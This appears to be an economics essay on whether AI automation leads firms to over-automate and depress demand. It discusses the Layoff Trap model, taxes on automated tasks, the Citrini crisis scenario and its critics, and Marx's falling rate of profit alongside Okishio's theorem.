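Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy by whether it brings the firms' own choice closer to their joint optimum. In the seven-firm example, the policies have these effects:

| Policy | What it changes in the model | Firms' choice | Joint optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Retraining that doubles income replacement to 60% | η rises | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
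| Basic income | Outside spending rises | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Profit tax | Every profit shrinks in proportion | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Workers own a fifth of profits | Workers spend part of the profits | 64.5% | 35% | 29.5 points |
| Workers own all profits | Workers spend half of the profits | 61% | 35% | 26 points |
| Tax of 30p per automated task | *s* falls by 30p | 35% | 35% | None |

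Retraining narrows the gap because automation does less damage when displaced workers find decently paid work, so more automation is worthwhile. Firms also automate slightly more. If retraining led people to better-paid jobs than the ones they lost (η above one), automation would raise rivals' sales, and firms would automate too little. The same formula would then give a subsidy.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model basic income as a fixed sum that the government pays to everyone out of general revenue. People spend more, but automating one more task still saves the firm 70p and costs it 5p in sales, so its choice does not change. Higher profits may also attract new firms, which would widen the gap a little. They add that this result does not cover every design of basic income.

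How the government funds the payments could greatly affect how much firms automate. In the example, a charge of 10p on each automated task would cut automation to about 55 per cent, while a payroll charge of 10p on each human task would raise it to about 75 per cent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows that the rule for raising the payment matters too. A fixed sum would become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, so the government would probably link the payment to total income or output. Each extra pound earned from capital, labour or AI would then also raise the payment, which works like a lower tax on all three. Linking the payment to the amount of capital instead would lower the effective tax on capital alone.

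A profit tax would not change how much a firm automates. If the government takes 30 per cent of profits, the automation rate that gives a firm the highest profit before tax also gives it the highest profit after tax. This assumes that firms can deduct the full cost of AI and its integration. If they could deduct wages but not AI, a profit tax would discourage automation.

When workers own shares, each firm gets back a little more of the spending it destroys by automating. But workers spend only half of any extra income on the industry's products, so even giving them all the profits works no better than having owners spend half the profits on those products. Firms would not share profits voluntarily, since a firm would recover only about 7p in sales for each pound it gave away.

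Bargaining over redundancy pay would also raise the cost of automating and give displaced workers more to spend. But the firm would bargain with its own workers, not with the owners of rival firms, who bear most of the lost sales.

### A tax on each automated task

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that a decision does to others. Here it is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) per automated task, the demand loss that falls on rivals. In the example the tax is 30p, which doubles the price of using AI, and each firm then cuts automation back to 35 per cent.

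Whether the owners welcome the tax depends on who receives the revenue. The tax raises 10.5p per task-position, more than the 6.1p the firms gain from automating at the best rate. If the government returns all the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, they keep the 6.1p. If it gives all the revenue to workers, who spend half of it in the industry, the firms gain about 0.9p, compared with 1.6p without the tax. Workers' income rises from 54.5p to 86p. The government would have to return about a seventh of the revenue to the firms to leave the owners no worse off than without the tax.

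Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the money on displaced workers, including on retraining them. That would raise η over time, so the tax could shrink. They also argue that an imprecise tax is much better than none, because the loss grows with the square of the gap. A tax of 15p would close half the gap but recover three-quarters of the lost profit.

By the same arithmetic, a mistaken tax is costly. Suppose the government charges 30p because it believes displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, when new jobs actually replace all of it. No demand is then lost, and the tax cuts automation from 70 per cent, the best level for the firms, to 40 per cent. This wastes 4.5p per task-position, the same amount the tax would have saved if the government had been right. The case for the tax therefore depends on knowing reasonably well what share of their pay displaced workers recover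 (η).

Other economists have proposed taxing automation for different reasons. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) study workers who trained for routine jobs and can no longer change occupation. They find that the government should tax robots until those workers retire. The tax can then end because younger people can choose their occupations knowing what robots will do. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) derive a formula that calculates the best tax using a technology's measured effect on wages at different income levels. They find that the best tax may fall as automation advances, even if inequality is growing.

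In both studies, the government accepts less efficient production because income taxes alone cannot spread income as evenly. Beraja and Zorzi argue for slowing automation because displaced workers lack credit, as the third section explains. None of these arguments requires firms to harm one another's sales, so a tax on automation could be justified even if the Layoff Trap did not exist. But a tax meant to protect a generation of routine workers should end when they retire, while one meant to correct for lost sales should last as long as displaced workers recover less than they lost.

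Any such tax needs a workable definition of an automated task. A tax office can compare payroll records with a firm's spending on AI, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest. Automation would be fairly easy to identify this way at a call centre that replaces half its staff, but much harder at a new firm that never employed anyone to do the work, or when an architect uses AI to draw more designs. A charge per token would also apply to AI that helps people without replacing them.

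If only one country introduced the tax, firms could move the automated work abroad. The paper therefore suggests international coordination or a charge at the border, like those in carbon policy. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, describes a related problem for countries that buy their AI from foreign owners. Their tax base shrinks, and ownership of capital gradually moves abroad, where a wealth tax on residents cannot reach it. A tax on each automated task could apply to the domestic firms that use the AI, whoever owns it, but it would raise their costs relative to foreign competitors.

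### Where the lost sales go

In the basic model, firms keep producing the same amount when spending falls, so the price must drop, and buyers keep the revenue that firms lose. In the seven-firm example with outside spending of £10, total spending falls from £13.50 to £11.91 and the price falls by about 12 per cent, so outside buyers get about 13 per cent more for the same money. Economists call a side effect that works through prices a pecuniary externality. It need not waste anything, because one side gains what the other loses.

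That does not make the automation in the example worthwhile. For each automated task, workers lose 70p, buyers gain 35p and owners gain 35p before integration costs, so the gains only offset the workers' loss. The machine costs 30p and frees a worker who can earn only 30p elsewhere. This is the same kind of waste as in the warehouse example in the third section, and it would remain even if rival firms lost no sales.

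Lost demand does more damage if prices do not fall. Firms would be left with unsold goods and produce less, and buyers would no longer gain what firms lose. This is how a recession works, but a model that assumes firms always sell all their output cannot capture it.

### How large the demand loss could be

A value of 0.5 for λ means that workers spend half their pay on their own industry's products, which is far too high for a narrow industry. If software staff spent 2 per cent of their pay on software, the demand loss in the example would be 1.4p and the gap just over one percentage point. A λ of 0.5 is plausible only for an industry broad enough to include most of the shops and services that households use. But the owners, the AI suppliers and the displaced workers' new employers would then probably be customers or members of the same "industry", and the model would have to include their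 spending too.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider it cautious to model a single industry, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. They are right that a software firm ignores the restaurant meals its former staff no longer buy, and restaurants may lose far more than other software firms. But restaurants may also gain customers among the people who own or supply the AI. The net effect depends on the difference between what the former staff stop spending and what the owners and suppliers start spending.

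AI suppliers matter more than the paper's extensions suggest. The model assumes that none of the 30p a firm pays for AI is spent on the industry's products. If the suppliers and their staff spent half of it on those products, 15p would come back, reducing the demand loss to 20p and the gap to 17 points. Little of the money may return if the suppliers are in another country. The model also leaves out the actions of governments and central banks, which affect total spending.

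The value of η is the most important assumption. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) found that people who lost their jobs suffered large and lasting falls in earnings, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas take as evidence that η is below one. They also expect AI to learn newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them, according to Business Wire's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*.

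That is good evidence about the people who lose their jobs, but sales depend on everybody's income. A displaced weaver might never have earned a decent wage again, while cheaper cloth created work for tailors elsewhere. His own replacement rate would be low, but the rate for the whole economy could be above one. The economy-wide rate may also be well below one in the first year and above one after twenty, but a single-period model can include only one value. Firms could therefore automate too fast during a rapid transition even if automation eventually made almost everyone richer.

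Treating all firms as identical is another simplification. The paper predicts that the problem will be worst in industries with many competitors. In the formula, the gap does grow with the number of firms, but only from 30 points with seven firms to 35 with very many, while doubling the integration friction halves it. Setting up AI also costs small firms more per task, so a market with thousands of them may automate less than one with seven large firms.

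### What the trap would look like in practice

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a weakness in how competitive markets work, not as something that has already happened. They accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough. Economists could observe it only if AI displaced more workers than it has so far.

They propose falling profits alongside mass layoffs as the sign. They suggest looking for it in customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms, where many competitors are adopting similar tools and, in finance, regulators already collect detailed reports. This sign alone would not be enough, because a recession also causes both, and ordinary competition can too if firms cut staff to save money and then have to pass the savings on to customers. A better test would be whether firms' sales fell most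 where their own displaced workers had been important customers.

Announced layoffs have grown since the paper came out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026), an article from BIEN, a network that promotes the study of basic income, reports a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas for May 2026. American employers cited AI for 38,579 of 97,006 announced job cuts, or 40 per cent, up from 7 per cent in January. The cuts attributed to AI still equal under 3 per cent of the layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary month, and employers' explanations are unreliable. Even an accurate count would not show how much of their pay the laid-off workers recovered. Economists could learn that only by following them into their next jobs.

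## Whether spending in the whole economy would collapse

When firms save on wages, they keep the money as profit, pay it to AI suppliers, or pass it on to customers through lower prices. Spending in the whole economy falls only if those who gain spend less than the workers would have, and nothing else makes up the difference.

Economists divide spending on a country's output into four parts:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports.

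Investment here means buying or building things used in production, such as data centres. It doesn't include buying shares. Net exports are exports minus imports.

Suppose $100 billion a year moves from workers who spend 90 per cent of their income to owners who spend 40 per cent. Workers spend $90 billion less and owners spend $40 billion more, so consumption falls by $50 billion. If investment, public spending or net exports rise by $50 billion, total spending stays the same. If they don't, the businesses and workers who lose that $50 billion of income also spend less. If each dollar of lost income reduces spending by another 50 cents, the total fall is $100 billion.

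The equation holds in a depression as well as in a boom, because output falls when firms stop making things they cannot sell. It therefore doesn't rule out a slump, but it does mean that the income from whatever is produced must go to someone.

### The Citrini scenario

The best-known story of such a slump is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which circulated as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The investment research firm wrote it as a fictional memo dated June 2028 and presents it as a scenario, not a prediction.

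In the story, AI coding tools become so good during 2026 that companies threaten to write their own software instead of renting it. Software firms have to cut their prices, and because they charge per employee, they also lose sales when their customers lay people off. The software firms then dismiss staff and spend part of the savings on AI. In early 2027, AI shopping assistants start to compare every price, which wipes out the margins of travel sites, delivery apps and card companies. Dismissed professionals take worse jobs and push down wages there. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up making $45,000 as an Uber driver.

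A recession begins by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies default on loans funded partly by life-insurance customers' savings, and share prices crash in November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent, shares are 38 per cent below their peak, and investors doubt whether well-paid professionals can repay their mortgages. The labour share has fallen from 56 to 46 per cent in four years, and politicians are still arguing about what to do.

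In most recessions, firms cut investment until conditions improve. In this scenario, they keep buying AI because it replaces payroll. For example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Citrini Research concludes that the spiral has "no natural brake".

On the same figures, the staff lose $30 million, the AI supplier gains $15 million, and the company's owners or customers gain the other $15 million. Citrini Research uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that no such thing exists, because every dollar of output is somebody's income. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a rebuttal by a large trading firm, adds that demand cannot collapse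 while measured output rises.

Both are right about Ghost GDP, but the scenario doesn't depend on it. Output in the story rises in 2026 and falls in 2027, which breaks no accounting rule. The story doesn't explain why those who gain spend so little. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* makes explicit that AI has to destroy white-collar jobs without replacing them, and that the money it earns has to stay inside the AI sector.

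### A stress test with equations

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a similar spiral. In the model, firms replace workers, wages and sales fall, and the squeeze on profits leads firms to automate faster. New tasks for people counteract this. Chen, who works in electrical and computer engineering at New York University, describes the paper as a stress test, like the ones regulators run on banks, not a forecast.

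The outcome depends mostly on how fast AI improves. If its capability grows 5 per cent a year, new tasks roughly keep up. In the rapid case, with growth of 20 per cent a year and no government response, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years. In the extreme case, with growth of 40 per cent, it falls by 15 to 30 per cent. Chen compares the rapid case to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when American consumption fell by 5 per cent. But that fall took a year and a half, so the rapid case would be a gradual decline over ten years rather than a crash.

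Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different combinations of assumptions. The middle result was harmless, but about 14 per cent of the runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30 per cent. That share depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

The jobs most exposed to AI are often well paid, and well-paid people do much of the spending. The top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending. If that group lost a tenth of its income and cut its spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by 4.7 to 6.5 per cent. These figures include lost salaries but not gains on shares, which go mostly to the richest households. Some of the people who lose pay would get part of it back as shareholders, but a young engineer with a mortgage and few savings would not.

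In the model, the size and timing of government transfers strongly affect the labour share. In the rapid case, a transfer rate of 10 per cent that starts within six months keeps the labour share above 40 per cent. If the rate is 3 per cent and the government takes more than two years to act, the labour share falls by more than 40 per cent.

There are good reasons not to lean on these numbers.

- Chen assumes that people spend 85 per cent of income from work and only 15 per cent of income from capital, and acknowledges that studies put the second figure at 30 to 40 per cent. With a labour share of 56 per cent, Chen's assumption implies that consumption is 54 per cent of output. The true American figure is 68 per cent. Using 35 per cent for capital income gives 63 per cent, which is much closer, and weakens the spiral.
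- Nothing in the model's equations makes investment rise when profits do, although that is the main way in which unspent profits return to the economy.
- The proof of when the spiral becomes explosive seems to have a sign wrong. As printed, its condition for stability is easier to meet when AI replaces workers faster, which is the opposite of Chen's conclusion.

History also suggests that spending is not tightly linked to wages. The American labour share has fallen by about 19 per cent since 1960, yet consumption rose from about 61 to 68 per cent of output. Pensions, public health insurance, borrowing and rising wealth all helped people spend more than their wages would have allowed. But they offset a decline spread over sixty years, whereas in the Citrini scenario the labour share falls by almost as much in four.

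### Lower prices, and people with debts

In the opening example, owners kept the whole $100 billion. If competition forced firms to pass it all on to customers in lower prices, and customers spent 80 per cent of it, consumption would fall by $10 billion instead of $50 billion. If firms passed on half, consumption would fall by $30 billion.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman accepts that people whom AI harms would spend less, but expects cheaper goods to raise everyone else's real income and spending. He could find no case of a technology causing an economic crisis by wiping out an industry. Streaming destroyed video rental shops within a few years without causing one, and the 1990s technology boom led to a recession only when it ended.

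Albrecht calls prices the natural brake that Citrini Research overlooked. The software companies' lost revenue is a saving for their customers, and people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. Barro, in his newsletter Very Serious, asks why productivity gains that raise most people's real incomes would make consumption collapse. He assumes that most people's real incomes would rise, which Citrini Research disputes.

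Whether lower prices make up for lost wages depends on which prices fall. Chen points out that firms with little competition can keep the savings from automation as profit, and that households spend heavily on housing, health care and education, where AI may cut costs slowly. A laid-off programmer gains little from cheaper software if her rent stays the same.

Debts don't shrink when prices fall, either. As the one exception to his argument, Krugman allows that AI could cause a recession if the losers were so deep in debt that they had to cut spending by much more than the winners raised theirs, but he sees no evidence of that. *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (Smith, 2026) also treats a financial crisis as one of two conceivable but unlikely ways an AI boom could crash the economy.

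Chen tries to show how the exception could arise. In the paper's formula, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting in a year. The chance rises to 18 per cent if their income falls by 20 per cent, and to 40 per cent if it falls by 30 per cent. But this borrower already spends two-thirds of their income on debt, far more than mortgage lenders normally allow. For someone who spends 36 per cent, a common guideline, the formula gives a default risk of about 0.05 per cent even after a 30 per cent pay cut. That figure is too low, because the formula ignores food and other bills. If the same person took the product manager's 75 per cent pay cut, the formula would give a risk of 97 per cent.

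A mortgage crisis would therefore require very large income losses for many borrowers, not just a general dip in professional pay. Chen adds that the losses would have to be lasting and hit many borrowers at the same time, and that lenders would have to be unable or unwilling to change the loan terms. Software companies with big loans look more fragile than homeowners, because lenders counted on the companies' revenue continuing to grow.

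### AI investment as demand

Owners can invest the profits they don't consume, and in 2026 they are investing heavily. In February, Citadel Securities put AI capital spending at $650 billion, about 2 per cent of American GDP. By the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $725 billion for the year, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This money pays builders, electricians and chip makers, who then spend their wages.

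A second note, Citadel Securities' *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (2026), even argues that the near-term danger is too much demand. Firms are paying for data centres now, but the extra output will come later, so AI could push prices up in the meantime.

In the Citrini scenario, the labour share falls by ten percentage points, which moves 10 per cent of GDP from workers to owners. If owners spend 50 cents less of each dollar than workers do, as in the opening example, consumption falls by 5 per cent of GDP. To replace it, AI investment would have to rise from 2 to 7 per cent of GDP and stay there, because workers lose the wages every year. Some of that investment would also go abroad, since data centres contain many imported chips.

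In the scenario, the big technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres and other capital. That $600–800 billion a year is barely more than they actually planned to spend in 2026, so it would replace little of the lost consumption. But it is doubtful that AI could take over so much white-collar work with so little extra equipment. Citadel Securities argues that this would take orders of magnitude more computing than firms use now. If so, either investment would grow much more and replace much of the lost consumption, or displacement would be much slower. Citrini Research could answer that each unit of computing does more work every year, which the falling prices described in the second section support.

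Citadel Securities also thinks that rising demand would make computing more expensive, until it cost more than the workers it was meant to replace. This might delay displacement but probably wouldn't limit it permanently, because high prices would also encourage companies to build more capacity.

AI investment can stop suddenly, which makes it a poor substitute for wages as a source of demand. In *AI briefing*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens describes AI spending as strong but fragile while other parts of American demand are weak. He thinks the stock market has so far supported demand more than data centre construction has, because people spend more when their shares rise. If investors lost faith in AI, companies would build less and shareholders would spend less at the same time. Demand could then fall sharply even if AI had displaced very few workers.

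### What central banks and governments can do

Central banks respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow for a house or a factory. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, believes rapid productivity growth from AI leaves room for lower rates without inflation. Central banks will have less room to cut if AI investment raises inflation first, as Citadel Securities expects.

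Interest rate cuts stop working if people hoard money no matter how little it earns, which economists call a liquidity trap. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), argues that this happens only when prospects for investment are miserable, and that AI would make them good.

Chen correctly objects that low interest rates cannot restore the labour share, but total spending can recover even if the labour share does not. A more serious problem is that low rates also make machines cheaper to finance. Firms might borrow to automate more, so a central bank could keep spending up while speeding the shift of income to owners.

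Governments can give money directly to people who will spend it. In the opening example, a government using borrowed money would have to give workers about $56 billion to close the $50 billion gap, because they would spend only 90 per cent of it. If it taxed the owners instead, it would have to move the full $100 billion back to workers, because each dollar of tax would cut the owners' spending by 40 cents.

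In the Citrini scenario, federal revenue drops to 12 per cent below forecast just as more people need help, because American governments rely heavily on taxes on pay. But owners who save most of their profits have to put the money somewhere, and government bonds are an obvious place, so the government should be able to borrow cheaply under these conditions. Over a longer period, it could tax profits more and wages less.

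Governments would find it harder to act quickly than to find the money. Chen estimates that interest rates can change within weeks or months and that unemployment benefits rise almost automatically, while new transfer programmes take one to three years and changes such as retraining take three to ten. A legislature that waits for clear evidence could easily be two years late. The delay would deepen a slump, but democratic governments seem unlikely to do nothing for a decade while unemployment stays at 10 per cent.

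### New things to buy

Cowen's main argument is that AI would create goods people want so badly that they would spend on them even after losing their jobs. He thinks falling prices would also make their savings go further. The argument holds for people who have savings, but not for laid-off workers who have none.

*The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026) extends the argument to jobs. George is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested billions of dollars in AI companies and would suffer if governments restricted them. He accuses the pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed. He argues that human wants keep growing, so cheaper production should lead to new kinds of work. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports George's examples.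 Farm machinery removed about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century, and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. The spreadsheet eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs, while the number of financial analysts grew by about 1.5 million.

George's history is good evidence against the view that work must run out as machines do more of it, but it doesn't show that people will do the new work. Citrini Research replies that AI is getting better at the tasks displaced workers would move to, and Korinek has said that successful artificial general intelligence would make labour optional for the economy. Wants also don't create sales unless people have money to spend. A person with no income may want the new medicine as much as anyone, but its maker earns nothing from her.

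### Owners and machines alone

If most people earned very little, could firms survive by selling to owners and to one another? The spending equation gives an answer. Leave out government and trade, and suppose workers spend everything they earn. All income is wages plus profits, and all spending is workers' consumption plus owners' consumption plus investment. Wages and workers' consumption cancel out, which leaves

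profits = owners' consumption + investment.

Owners as a group can therefore make profits without selling to workers. In an economy with no wages and an output of $1,000 billion, owners could consume $400 billion and spend $600 billion on new machines, and all output would be sold. One firm might make yachts, another might make chips for the yacht maker's robots, and a third might build power stations for both.

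This works only as long as owners want to invest everything they don't consume. Suppose the few owners become more cautious and cut investment to $300 billion, while still consuming 40 per cent of their income. If prices don't adjust, output falls by half to $500 billion, the level at which investment equals the other 60 per cent. Demand is steadier when millions of workers spend most of their pay on food and rent.

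Owners also need a reason to keep building. Albrecht quotes the economist Steinberg, who says that investing in AI makes sense only if there is income to buy what it produces. The owners' own income would be enough if they wanted ever more luxury, vast projects such as settlements in space, or simply to own more. In the last case, machines would mostly make other machines, and the economy would depend on a few people always wanting to own more.

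Many existing firms would not survive the change. A supermarket chain or a maker of family cars cannot stay in business with only a few thousand rich customers, even if total spending is at a record high. Some owners would lose their businesses while the owners of chip factories and power stations grew richer.

### Slumps and a rich economy full of poor people

The debate about Citrini often runs together three outcomes.

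| Outcome | What happens to output | Why it continues | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary slump | It falls, then recovers | Debts, fear and slow policy | Lower interest rates, public spending, new jobs |
| A lasting slump | It stays below what the economy could produce | Owners save more than firms want to invest, even at very low interest rates | Large transfers or public investment |
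| A rich economy in which most people have little to spend | It keeps growing | Owners' consumption and investment replace workers' spending | A change in who receives the income |

A temporary slump is quite possible. A fast wave of layoffs or a crash in AI shares could cause one if the government reacted late, and smaller shocks have started recessions before.

A lasting slump is much harder to produce. Citadel Securities says it would take rapid adoption, near-total replacement of workers, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. Replacement wouldn't have to be near-total, since a smaller fall in wages could depress spending for years if nothing offset it. But the offsetting forces would all have to fail together for a long time. Investment, for example, would have to stay weak even though AI was profitable enough to replace most workers.

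The economists' replies do not rule out a rich economy in which most people have little to spend. Cowen expects the economy to keep going "whether or not the resulting distribution pleases your sense of morality". Something similar but milder has happened before. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", the period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen, who coined the term, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. British industry did not run out of customers during the first pause, and its owners had little commercial reason to end it.

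## Marx's argument that replacing workers lowers the rate of profit

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Vol. III* (1894) that as firms replaced workers with machines, each pound they invested would earn less profit. This could hurt owners even if they sold everything they made. His argument rests on his view that only human labour produces profit.

### Where profit comes from

For Marx, the value of a product is the labour time it normally takes to make, including the labour that went into the machines and materials. Suppose a weaver works eight hours a day, and her wage buys goods that took four hours to make. She adds eight hours of value to the cloth and gets four back. The employer keeps the other four, which Marx called surplus value and considered the source of all profit. Her loom took 1,000 hours to build and weaves 10,000 metres before it wears out, so it adds a tenth of an hour to the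 value of each metre. On this theory, a machine passes on the value of the labour used to make it but creates no new value.

Marx divided a firm's outlay into constant capital, C, which pays for machines and materials, and variable capital, V, which pays wages. If S is surplus value, the rate of profit is

*r* = S/(C + V).

Suppose that workers spend half the day earning their own wages, so that S equals V, and that a firm lays out £100.

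| | Machines and materials (C) | Wages (V) | Surplus value (S) | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mechanising | £50 | £50 | £50 | 50% |
| After mechanising | £80 | £20 | £20 | 20% |

The rate falls although the firm makes as much from each pound of wages as before.

Total profit can grow while the rate of profit falls. In one of Marx's examples, capital triples from 6 million to 18 million, while wages and surplus value each rise from 2 million to 3 million. Profit rises by half, but the rate halves from 33⅓ to 16⅔ per cent. The owners as a group are richer despite the lower rate. Marx still thought the falling rate dangerous, because owners invest for the prospect of a good return. He expected it to discourage new firms and drive others into speculation, with repeated crises. Each crisis would wipe out part of the value of existing capital, which would slow the fall for a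 while.

### Why firms mechanise anyway

Marx wrote in a later chapter of *Capital Vol. III* that no capitalist willingly adopts a method that lowers his own rate of profit. Suppose a roll of cloth sells for £10, and a new loom cuts the labour in it by a fifth. The first mill to install the loom can charge £9.50, take customers from its rivals and still earn extra profit. Its rivals then have to buy the loom too, and the price drops to £8, which eliminates the extra profit. Every mill now employs fewer workers for each pound invested. Like the two supermarkets in the first section, each mill has made a sensible choice, but if Marx is right, they all end up with a lower rate of profit.

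Marx argued that there is a limit to how far employers can make up for replaced workers by getting more unpaid work out of those they keep. In his example, 24 workers who each do two unpaid hours a day provide 48 hours of surplus labour. Two workers on twelve-hour days could not match that even if all their work were unpaid, because they work only 24 hours between them.

Marx called the fall a tendency because he saw several forces working against it, which he listed in the chapter on counteracting influences:

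- Employers make people work longer or harder.
- They push wages below the normal cost of a worker's living.
- Machines and materials become cheaper, so C grows more slowly than the amount of equipment.
- Displaced workers accept low pay, which supports new industries that use a lot of labour.
- Foreign trade brings in cheaper food and materials, and investment abroad may earn more.
- Some shareholders, such as those of the railways, accept low dividends, and their capital stays out of the calculation of the average rate.

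Cheaper machines are the exception that matters most for AI, because the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. The law is hard to test because its defenders can attribute any rise in profits to one of its many exceptions. Marx wrote that the law's effects become pronounced only in certain circumstances and over long periods. Reading Capital's *Chapter 13* notes that the Marx scholar Michael Heinrich rejects the law and that others have defended it against him.

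### Okishio's theorem

The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio (1961) proved in *Technical changes and the rate of profit* that once everyone has adopted a cheaper technique, the general rate of profit cannot fall if real wages, meaning what a worker's pay can buy, stay the same.

An imaginary economy that produces only grain shows why. Farmers use the grain as seed, horse feed and wages. Twenty workers, paid one sack each, produce 100 sacks. A new method uses more horses and only five workers.

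| | Seed and feed | Wages | Harvest | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60 sacks | 20 sacks | 100 sacks | 25% |
| New method, same pay | 70 sacks | 5 sacks | 100 sacks | 33% |
| New method, pay doubled | 70 sacks | 10 sacks | 100 sacks | 25% |
| New method, pay tripled | 70 sacks | 15 sacks | 100 sacks | 18% |

With pay unchanged, the ratio of C to V rises from 3 to 14, as Marx expected. But the ratio of S to V also rises, from 1 to 5, because each worker now produces far more than they are paid. Marx's examples kept S equal to V. Keeping them equal here would require tripling each worker's pay, and the rate of profit would then fall.

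Marx's calculation about unpaid hours doesn't support his law of the falling rate of profit either. Mechanisation does lower the ceiling on the rate of profit, which is the rate if workers were paid nothing, from 67 per cent with the old method to 43 per cent with the new one. But with constant pay, every further cost-cutting method raises the actual rate, which can never exceed the ceiling. The ceiling therefore can't drop below the 25 per cent that farmers started with.

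In an economy with many products, prices change as well. Bowles (1981), in *Technical change and the profit rate*, gives a short proof. Take a new technique that costs less than the old one at current prices. Now imagine a wasteful version that uses extra amounts of one input, just enough to make it cost the same as the old technique. If an industry adopted the wasteful version, its costs would not change, so no price would change and the general rate of profit would stay where it was. The real technique uses less of one input than the wasteful version and no more of any other. A mathematical theorem by Georg Frobenius shows that such a saving raises the general rate. (If neither firms nor workers use the product, the rate stays the same.)

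*Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit* (Nakatani and Hagiwara, 1997) summarises Okishio's complaint that Marx ignored whether a new technique would be profitable. The complaint is a little unfair, because Marx saw that firms adopt only techniques that are profitable for them. In an example in *Capital*, a machine reduces the total labour in a product from 22 shillings' worth to 21, but the capitalist refuses it because his own costs stay at 20 shillings. Marx didn't work out, however, how the cheaper product then lowers everyone else's costs.

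### Replies to Okishio

As Bowles points out, the theorem allows the rate of profit to fall when real wages rise. It also assumes that land and other natural resources are not scarce. But a fall caused by higher wages is closer to Ricardo's explanation than to Marx's. According to Liu, Ricardo blamed rising wages, while Marx blamed mechanisation itself. Marx called the wage explanation absurd, except in unusual cases.

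Some Marxists reject the theorem because it leaves out time. Freeman (2012), in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, argues that it holds only when equations determine all prices simultaneously. *The Okishio Theorem*, an essay from the same school, accepts the mathematics but denies that the economic conclusion follows. In the grain economy, suppose a sack costs £1 at planting but 90p at harvest because the new method has made grain cheaper. The farmer spends £75 and takes in £90, a return of 20 per cent, below the original 25 per cent.

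Falling prices hurt people who bought equipment when it was expensive, and this could matter for AI chips, which lose value quickly. But the farmer's £90 still buys 100 sacks, and he invested only 75. If the price settles at 90p, next year's return is 33 per cent. The objection better explains how rapid progress can cause losses for existing owners than why returns must keep falling.

Anwar Shaikh objects that firms may not choose techniques as Okishio assumed. Suppose a factory ties up £100 of capital, costs £80 a year to run and sells £100 of goods a year, a return of 20 per cent. A more automated factory would tie up £200 and cost £70 to run, a return of 15 per cent. Firms that behaved as Okishio assumed would not build it. But its owner could cut prices until the same goods sold for £78, at which point the older factories would lose money and the new one would still earn 4 per cent. Owners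 who fear that a rival will do this may all build the automated factory and end up with a lower return. It is less clear why anyone would start, since accepting 4 per cent makes little sense unless the price cut drives rivals out for good.

Shaikh's criticism led Li, Gu and Liang to test the theorem on American non-financial companies from 1947 to 2018. In their preliminary results, more capital relative to labour was associated with a higher long-run rate of profit once they adjusted for real wages, which supports Okishio over Marx. But mechanisation may itself raise wages, and the adjustment removes any effect it has on profit by changing wages.

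### Machines that make machines

The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev went further and removed labour altogether. Because of his *Economic Essays* (1904, republished in 2001), many Western economists have regarded him as the founder of the approach that Okishio and others later used to analyse profit.

Suppose that one machine, without workers or other inputs, produces 1.2 machines in a year and then wears out. An owner who starts with 100 machines ends the year with 120. After replacing the original 100, he has 20 left to sell or use, so his rate of profit is 20 per cent. Nobody has worked, so Marx's S and V are both zero and his formula gives a rate of zero. The price of machines doesn't affect the 20 per cent rate, because the owner's outlay and output are both machines.

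The example leaves out everything the machines need but cannot make, such as land and energy. If these cost the machines' owner the equivalent of 15 machines, his profit falls to 5 per cent and the owners of the land and energy get the rest. Automation can therefore squeeze profits when natural resources are scarce, but because of rent rather than the absence of workers.

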